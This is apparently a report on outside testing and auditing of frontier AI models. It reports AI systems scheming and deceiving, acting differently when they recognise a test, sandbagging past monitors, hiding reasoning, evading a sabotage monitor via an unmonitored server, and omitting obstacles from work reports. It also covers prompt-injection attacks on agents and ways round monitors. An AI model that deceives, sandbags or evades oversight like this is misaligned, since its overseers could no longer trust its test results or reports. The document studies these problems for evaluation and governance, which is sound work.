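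In 2025, CAISI also found faults in an American product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. After early access and then further work on the released version, the testers combined two software vulnerabilities with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI described it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) and said it had repaired the fault within one business day. A conventional security test or a list of harmful questions would probably have missed the problem, because each half of the attack looked fairly harmless alone.

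### A public competition to attack agents

In spring 2025 the company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest to attack AI agents, with UK AISI's involvement. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which covered 22 models in 44 realistic settings. Contestants tried to make the agents break their own rules, for example by opening private data or making forbidden payments. According to UK AISI, 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

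These "vulnerabilities", as the institute calls them, are better read as successful attacks, because many must be variations on the same trick. They amount to 3.4 per cent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries and a 97 per cent chance in 100. This fits the contest's other finding that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to fool.

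Agents have since become much more resistant to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79 per cent of the company's automated attacks using instructions hidden in other material, up from 96.23 per cent. OpenAI measured this itself, using a family of attackers it also uses in training, and about 2 in 1,000 attempts still succeed. Gray Swan also tested the model's robustness.

### Agreeing that risk is low while rejecting the argument

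Some evaluators examine a developer's reasoning instead of the model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It covered models up to 15 July, including an internal one slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The report argued that models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from kinds of misalignment that were known or arose only in particular contexts. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had previously rated this risk "very low".

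In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR ran no new tests and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

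An evaluator can agree with a developer that a model's risk is low while rejecting the developer's argument for that conclusion. For a model to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, it must be capable of doing so and inclined to, and the safeguards must fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator puts the chance that the model is capable at 2 per cent, the chance that a capable model is inclined to at 30 per cent, and the chance that safeguards then fail at 50 per cent. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.3 per cent. If the developer insists that the middle figure is 1 per cent, the evaluator can reply that the evidence falls far short of showing that, and still agree that the overall risk is small.

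The disagreement becomes important as models improve. If the next model has an 80 per cent chance of being capable enough, the evaluator's estimate rises to 12 per cent, while the developer's is still only 0.4 per cent. A conclusion that a model is safe because its ability is limited therefore won't stay valid for long, and a company that believed its model was safe for other reasons might not notice the change.

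METR has taken a similar position on another danger, that AI could automate research and speed up progress faster than people can manage. Early in 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

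### Has an outside finding ever stopped a release?

The closest an outside evaluator has come to vetoing a release was in 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even to its own staff. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Anthropic had seen much the same problems in its own tests, so it is unclear how much difference Apollo made.

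The other tests with a clear date had less effect on what went on sale:

| Model | Outside evaluator | Timing of the test | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (early version) | Apollo Research | Before release | Trained the model further and released a later version |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Before release | Changed the safeguards, which UK AISI could not verify |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Before release | Began a limited release on the day METR published |
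| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Before release | Released the model 25 days before UK AISI published |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | After release | Repaired the fault within one business day |
| DeepSeek's models | CAISI | After release | Could not recall weights that anyone could already download |

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol's release to most customers at the government's request. R&D World reports that OpenAI first offered the model to "trusted partners" on 26 June. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, and did not attribute the delay to a fault in the model.

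The clearest case of tests stopping a release involved a company's own tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. On the same day, UK AISI published its findings about simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale.

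OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a launch over results it could have kept to itself. The company has also said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But it set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as falling short. According to OpenAI's account in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how much worse the shelved model was than the two that customers can use.

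A company's own testers can also start months before the launch, test every intermediate version, and speak to the person who decides. An outside evaluator who gets a few days with a nearly finished model usually arrives too late for any realistic changes except to filters and instructions.

### Repairs and unpublished results

Whether a fault can be fixed depends mostly on what kind it is. Conventional software flaws are the easiest to fix, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows, and jailbreaks are the next easiest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) commits the company to reproducing each reported jailbreak, countering it and testing again, and UK AISI's work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses for the companies to work on. But a fix blocks only the attacks someone has found, and UK AISI keeps finding more. Tendencies such as cheating or overstepping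 a task's limits have proved the hardest to fix. They come from training, so a developer has to retrain the model and then show that the behaviour has gone, rather than moved to situations the tests don't cover.

Nobody publishes a count of the reported faults that developers have repaired. The public record contains a few well-described successes and a larger number of findings with no recorded outcome. Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months.

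Much of the evidence stays private, though the amount varies widely between evaluations. METR published its study of the four companies' internal models with almost no important redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its risk report but removed nothing from it. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that drew on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers can see METR's conclusions and often its reasoning, but on the most sensitive questions they can't check whether the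 evidence supports those conclusions.

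## When is a passing result misleading?

A product can pass because the sample happened to miss its failures or because the attackers ran out of ideas. Larger samples and longer attacks can reduce these risks, but they don't help if the product behaves well only during the test.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them afterward. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

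A laboratory puts every car through the same driving cycle so that the results are comparable, but this also makes the test easy for software to recognise. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists the cues Volkswagen's software used, which included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel was a useful cue because no ordinary driver covers several miles without turning it. Together, the cues closely matched the official test procedure.

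*EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (NACS, 2015) reports that in September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers it would start looking for software that detects emissions tests, and would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. A road test removes most of the cues this software uses. But weather and traffic make road results less precise, so regulators still need the laboratory test to compare one car with another.

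Volkswagen's software cheated because people had written it to cheat, so investigators could look for the code. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. AI developers can build in hidden behaviour too. Willison (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic announced it would silently limit a model's help with some kinds of AI development, in about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and withdrew the policy after researchers protested. A tester would have noticed the limits only by asking about those subjects and knowing what a full answer looked like.

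A model can also come to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use without anyone intending it, because its training data include many tests and much writing about testing. No specific line of code produces the difference in that case, and the developer may not know about it.

### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research programme LASR Labs and UK AISI, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model questions such as whether the answer was going to a user or to an evaluator. When a test record was paired with a record of real use, the models rated the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model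 tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors, and all three companies have since released more capable models.

That experiment measures what models can work out when asked, but they also mention being tested unprompted. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples, and in 51 per cent at the highest reasoning effort, OpenAI reports. GPT-5.5 did so in 28 per cent. Apollo also found that data falsification in one scenario fell from 36 of 100 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol to 17 of 10,000 with GPT-6 Astra. But it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

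A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the activations of six open models, meaning the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. In every model, a simple calculation on these numbers could separate test questions from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would show it.

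Heidari and colleagues also found evidence that this ability arises in training. They could compare training stages in two models. In both, the distinction was already present after the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text, and it became clearer after training on example answers. Li and colleagues cite a similar trend in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which voiced awareness in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent by the end.

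### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does not make the result misleading if the model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use, and some evidence suggests that most models have done so. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models, in which only five had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than 1 per cent between the two settings. It also cites a 2026 study in which voicing awareness of a test had little effect on a model's behaviour.

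Other experiments have altered a model's awareness of being tested to see whether its behavior changes. In 2025, Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic then suppressed the awareness by altering the model's activations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

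The largest recent effect comes from a small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and the result is tentative. If it holds up, testers who told Fable 5.2 that the task was a test would have seen about a fifth as much cheating as testers who did not.

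Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that test awareness affects what models do. Its investigators read the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because a reader can't correct a score without knowing which way it is wrong.

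The older studies probably found little because the models were less capable. For a new model, the safest assumption is that awareness may matter, and the developer should measure how much.

### Making tests more realistic, or reading the model's activations

OpenAI's most realistic test of GPT-6 Astra used 54,218 tasks that its own staff had previously given to its coding agent. The company kept each earlier conversation, had the new model write the next turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools. GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time. It would choose a perfect imitation 50 per cent of the time.

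Even so, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is much better evidence than an invented scenario provides, though a model could still have been aware of a test without voicing it.

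Past tasks also contain few chances to do something catastrophic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable for this reason. Nobody currently puts a model in charge of most of the high-stakes work that worries testers, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details.

Developers can check how artificial their tests seem by comparing them with live use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer counted explicit mentions of testing in both. The rate was roughly the same as in live use for every safety test except the one for jailbreaks.

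Testers with access to a model's internals can look for signs of test awareness in its activations instead of relying on its output. They can also try to suppress that awareness, but this doesn't always work well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a marker whenever it classified its situation as a test. Telling the model that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the markers, while editing its activations reduced them less. That sentence is easy to add to a prompt, but future models may learn that testers use it.

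None of these remedies would catch a model that behaves well until it is certain the situation is real. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model can never be certain. They present this as an idea for discussion, without evidence that it works.

### Underperforming on purpose

In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score counts as a pass, so a model could pass by deliberately doing badly. Researchers call this sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform without getting caught, the model succeeded, even against monitors built to look for sandbagging.

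Testers usually look for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, because a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one. But GPT-6 Astra has considerable control over its written reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something else while answering a history question, GPT-6 Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a harder task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

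There is much less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. Brazilek and Ornament point to recent results in which models did worse on tests that appeared to be about safety than on those that appeared to be about ability. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, the model tried to game the test but was completely wrong about what it measured in about 70 per cent of samples. Such a model would often fail to game the test, but its score would still be unreliable.

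Testers can compare the model's score with its other work. If it fails a biology test but solves similar problems for researchers in daily use, they should distrust the score. They can also train a copy on correct solutions and see whether its score jumps after only a few examples. Neither method helps much with abilities that nobody uses openly and for which testers have no correct solutions.

### Test questions the model has already seen

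Suppose the medicines chatbot answers 90 per cent of new questions correctly and needs 95 per cent to pass. If it has memorised the answers to half the test, it will score 95 per cent (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90) and pass. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, where test questions often end up.

Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and programmers' discussions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. This takes considerable skill, but the resulting score doesn't show how well the model can find obscure information.

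Familiar questions can distort behaviour tests as well. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memorised benchmarks among the triggers for evaluation awareness. A model can behave more carefully just because it recognises a question, even if it doesn't remember the right answer.

A secret question set prevents memorisation only while it stays secret. Testing a model on the developer's computers gives the developer access to the questions, so testers need an agreement that the developer won't keep them or train on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions, and a model may still recognise the artificial style of a test it has never seen.

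Some developers disclose how much test material got into the training data. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic disclosed more about this than OpenAI and Google did in the documents it reviewed. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of particular tests and monitoring systems from the training data, though Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition so far. Filtering also wouldn't stop an agent from looking up the test online, as Claude Opus 4.6 effectively did.

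### Testers who did not try hard enough

Weak elicitation can also let a dangerous model pass. In the UK AISI tests described earlier, a tenfold increase in the token limit raised performance by up to 59 per cent. If a developer set its danger threshold at half the tasks, a model that completed 40 per cent of them with the lower limit would pass. If the higher limit raised its performance by 59 per cent, the same model would complete about 64 per cent and fail.

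The wording of a prompt can matter too. Li and colleagues found that questions that revealed one model's evaluation awareness very well could do little better than chance with another. Using the same questions for every model lowered the measured awareness by up to 8 percentage points, compared with choosing the best set for each model. Fixed questions normally make a product test fair, but here they made some models look less aware than they were.

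It is expensive to tune the tools and prompts for each model and add compute until the score levels off. Even then, the score may have leveled off only because the team ran out of good ideas. A second team with its own tools can sometimes show this. Neither team can test with tools that don't exist yet, but attackers will have them while the model is still in use.

### When laboratories disagree

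Two laboratories can get different results from the same model because of choices that seem minor. To measure evaluation awareness, a laboratory needs examples of real use, and another model has usually written the answers in them. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated records from a Claude model as more like real use than records from GPT or Gemini models. The model that produced the record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the tested models.

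Outsiders often can't check a result. Simula notes that some of Anthropic's headline figures depend on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use, and that this is common among leading developers.

Replication is easier with models whose weights are public. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an independent replication of earlier work on evaluation awareness, using 37 open models from seven families and the researchers' own computing setup. The researchers confirmed the phenomenon and ran a harmless control task to check that their method wasn't producing the result by itself. But they warn that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which aspect of awareness was measured.

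Replication exposes mistakes in one laboratory's software and makes it harder for a developer to report only favourable runs, but it doesn't expose mistakes that both laboratories share, such as a flawed set of questions. If OpenAI and UK AISI had also run each other's tests of GPT-6 Astra, readers would know whether the different scenarios fully explained the opposite rankings.

### Conditions that do not match real use

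A model may behave the same way in every test and still disappoint customers, as Epic's sepsis alarm did in Michigan, because the test left out something about how customers use it. For example, a test may leave out the language they speak. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* notes that the earlier studies it reviews used only English, and it compares matching requests in English and five Indian languages. If the medicines chatbot passed in English and then went on sale in India, the result would provide very little evidence of how it would answer a question in Hindi about a child's dose.

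Testers can sample more languages, users and settings, but only those they think of. Monitoring after release covers whatever people do with the system. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which let the model take actions. Such monitoring can reveal problems that no tester imagined, though often only after they have harmed someone.

Monitors can also miss misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is often shorter than its predecessor's and less likely to mention misbehaviour. In a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems, researchers told the model to carry out hidden sabotage. In one run, it sent a request to an unmonitored server and presented this as a permitted test. A specialised monitor that could see everything the model did failed to flag the request. The run shows that the model can evade a monitor when told to carry out sabotage, but it isn't evidence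 that the model would do so without that instruction.

### Are pass marks meaningless?

Despite the problems above, a pass mark still has some value for many products. Face-matching software that compares two photos can't detect a test unless someone builds in that ability, as Volkswagen did in its diesel cars, and a laboratory can keep its photos secret. The case against relying on a pass is strongest for behaviour tests of capable models, which can often detect that they are being tested.

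Even there, a test can still refute a safety claim. Suppose that half of all models are unsafe, that safe models pass a test 99 per cent of the time, and that unsafe ones pass 20 per cent of the time if they can't recognise the test and 90 per cent if they usually can. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values:

| | Unsafe models can't recognise the test | Unsafe models usually recognise it |
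|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model is safe after a pass | 83% | 52% |
| Chance that a model is unsafe after a failure | 99% | 91% |

When unsafe models usually recognise the test, a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is safe only from 50 to 52 per cent, so it is almost no evidence of safety. A failure is still strong evidence that the model is unsafe. Developers should therefore act quickly on a failure and hesitate to cite a pass as a reason for release.

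This reply assumes that safe models rarely fail, which is not certain. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can be hurt, its failures in these exercises are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. UK AISI is running further experiments to test whether this is the case.

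A model can mistake real systems for simulated ones. In earlier security incidents, other developers' models described parts of their surroundings as simulated when they were real, and then took unauthorised actions against real systems. A developer who wants to dismiss a failure because the model detected the test would therefore have to show that the model can reliably distinguish tests from real use.

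## Who should do the testing, with what access and at whose expense?

The value of a test result depends on who the tester is and how much access they had. Testers make many decisions that no specification covers, such as how long to keep looking for a jailbreak or whether an odd result deserves another week's work. A tester who needs the product to pass has a reason to stop early, and one who has never seen the company's records may not know where to look.

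### Five possible testers

A developer has to test its own model whatever anyone else does, because only its staff can easily start while training is still under way. But it competes on speed and market position while deciding whether its own precautions are good enough, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders must therefore check its claims. For general-purpose models, the candidates compare roughly as follows:

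| Tester | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Speed | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best | None | No outsider sees anything | Can start during training | Largest |
| A certifier the developer pays | Strong in conventional security, weaker on dangers specific to AI | Weak, since it wants repeat business | Relies on contracts | Fast once hired | Can grow with demand |
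| A non-profit evaluator | Strong in one or two fields | Fairly strong, but it needs the developer's permission | Relies on contracts and on-site rules | Fast, if the developer allows enough time | Usually tens of staff |
| A government institute | Strong, and can draw on classified knowledge | Strong towards developers, weaker towards ministers | Can handle state secrets | Varies by country | Over 100 technical staff at UK AISI, fewer resources at CAISI |
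| A state-funded research centre | Strong in cybersecurity and defence | Strong towards developers, weaker towards its sponsor | Has secure facilities | Adds a step before the decision | Existing staff, who also have other work |

Non-profits can refuse a developer's money and still depend on its goodwill, because the developer decides whether to invite them back. A government institute with legal powers wouldn't have this problem, but UK AISI and CAISI also test mostly by agreement.

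Brundage and colleagues would have private organisations rather than governments do most of the testing, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that an institution that wrote the rules, enforced them and did the testing would gain too much power. The first argument looks weak for Britain, since UK AISI reported £66 million in annual funding and more technical staff than any of the non-profits, but the second is stronger.

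The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors in the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Currently, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the order covers and decides which models meet it, so no outsider would catch an error. The research centres don't depend on developers' fees because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

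These centres would be much more independent of OpenAI or Anthropic than a paid certifier is. They would be less independent of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of them and also buys AI. That matters little when testing whether a model can hack a network, but could matter a great deal when testing a military product.

### A paid certifier: TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, chose and paid TÜV Rheinland to act as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland began certifying PIP's quality system in 1997. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. It did not inspect the implants or PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden the unapproved silicone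 from inspectors. French health officials found it in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. But the court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. An appeal court in Paris nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

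Payment doesn't fully explain this failure, because a state-funded certifier that followed the same rules could have missed the same fraud. But a certifier that its client can replace has little to gain from making unannounced visits that the law doesn't require. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones. An AI company could commit a similar fraud by giving the notified body one version of a model and selling another, and an announced visit probably wouldn't reveal it.

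### Delegated checks: Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates many of its checks on new aircraft to the manufacturer's engineers. The US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, and that by late 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. After test flights, Boeing let MCAS move the horizontal part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Key certification engineers at the FAA told the inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

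The Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 company survey later obtained by a House committee, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. The FAA also depended on Boeing, because it lacked the staff to do all the checks and got much of its information about the aircraft from the company. Congress tightened the system in 2020, and the FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf.

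The 737 MAX is a closer parallel to an AI developer's internal testing than PIP is, because Boeing's own employees did the checks, while PIP's certifier was a separate company. Unlike that testing, Boeing's checks looked official because of the FAA's approval. A regulator without enough AI specialists might be tempted to delegate in the same way, but it would still need enough experts of its own to notice what the developer had left out.

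### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

An independent tester with poor access may still reach the wrong conclusion. Different claims require different kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A particular failure or jailbreak occurs in the product as sold | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
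| Model without safeguards | The model can do a dangerous task, or strong elicitation failed to make it do so | Whether the model held back, and whether customers get the same version |
| Weights and internal activity | Further training does or doesn't bring out a hidden ability, and the model shows internal signs of recognising a test | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
| Staff and records | The company did or didn't follow its own rules, report its bad results and disclose its other models | Whether someone has concealed or falsified records |

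Many evaluators still get only the public interface. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, consider this access insufficient for third-party audits, and criticise the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no right to data or models. They also warn of "audit washing", in which a paid contractor gives a company the favourable report it wants. One advantage of public access is that a journalist or a rival can use it without the developer's permission and publish whatever they find.

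Access to staff and records matters because a company has many models. An evaluator might examine a well-behaved public chatbot while a more capable model with fewer restrictions works on the company's own code. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. The finding about the chatbot would be correct but would mislead anyone who took it as a verdict on the company. An evaluator could also find a product's login system and usage limits excellent while thieves copied the weights from a poorly protected research server.

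### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such limits visible. The levels indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
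| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Careless safety work, selective reporting of results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

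At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of its tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. That last check would address the AI version of PIP's fraud. AAL-3 auditors can examine anything and follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, several independent teams and tamper-evident records of how the company uses its computing hardware. This level could help two rival countries verify an agreement on AI.

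Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, the last two only with large investments. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea. The levels are still useful because they stop a company from presenting three weeks of testing as a full investigation.

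### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 the debate moved from access to models towards access to companies. The METR researcher described earlier carried out the first "embedded" assessment over three weeks in March, attacking Anthropic's monitoring software from inside the company. In July and August, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators couldn't question the model involved, and had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

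In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Within days, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter listing five conditions for such work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

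- evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings
- several organisations with different expertise, free to report where they disagree
- publication of methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for narrow reasons such as security
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report
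- the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff

The Forum's members are evaluators, who would benefit from these terms. But the PIP and Boeing cases suggest that an evaluator without such terms would be easy to mislead or pressure.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. The published terms fall well short of the Forum's conditions, although they vary between the four organisations.

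Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning and many past transcripts, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

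Apollo Research, which is examining the four claims about scheming described earlier, can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

METR will look only for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but it will have more freedom to set its own priorities.

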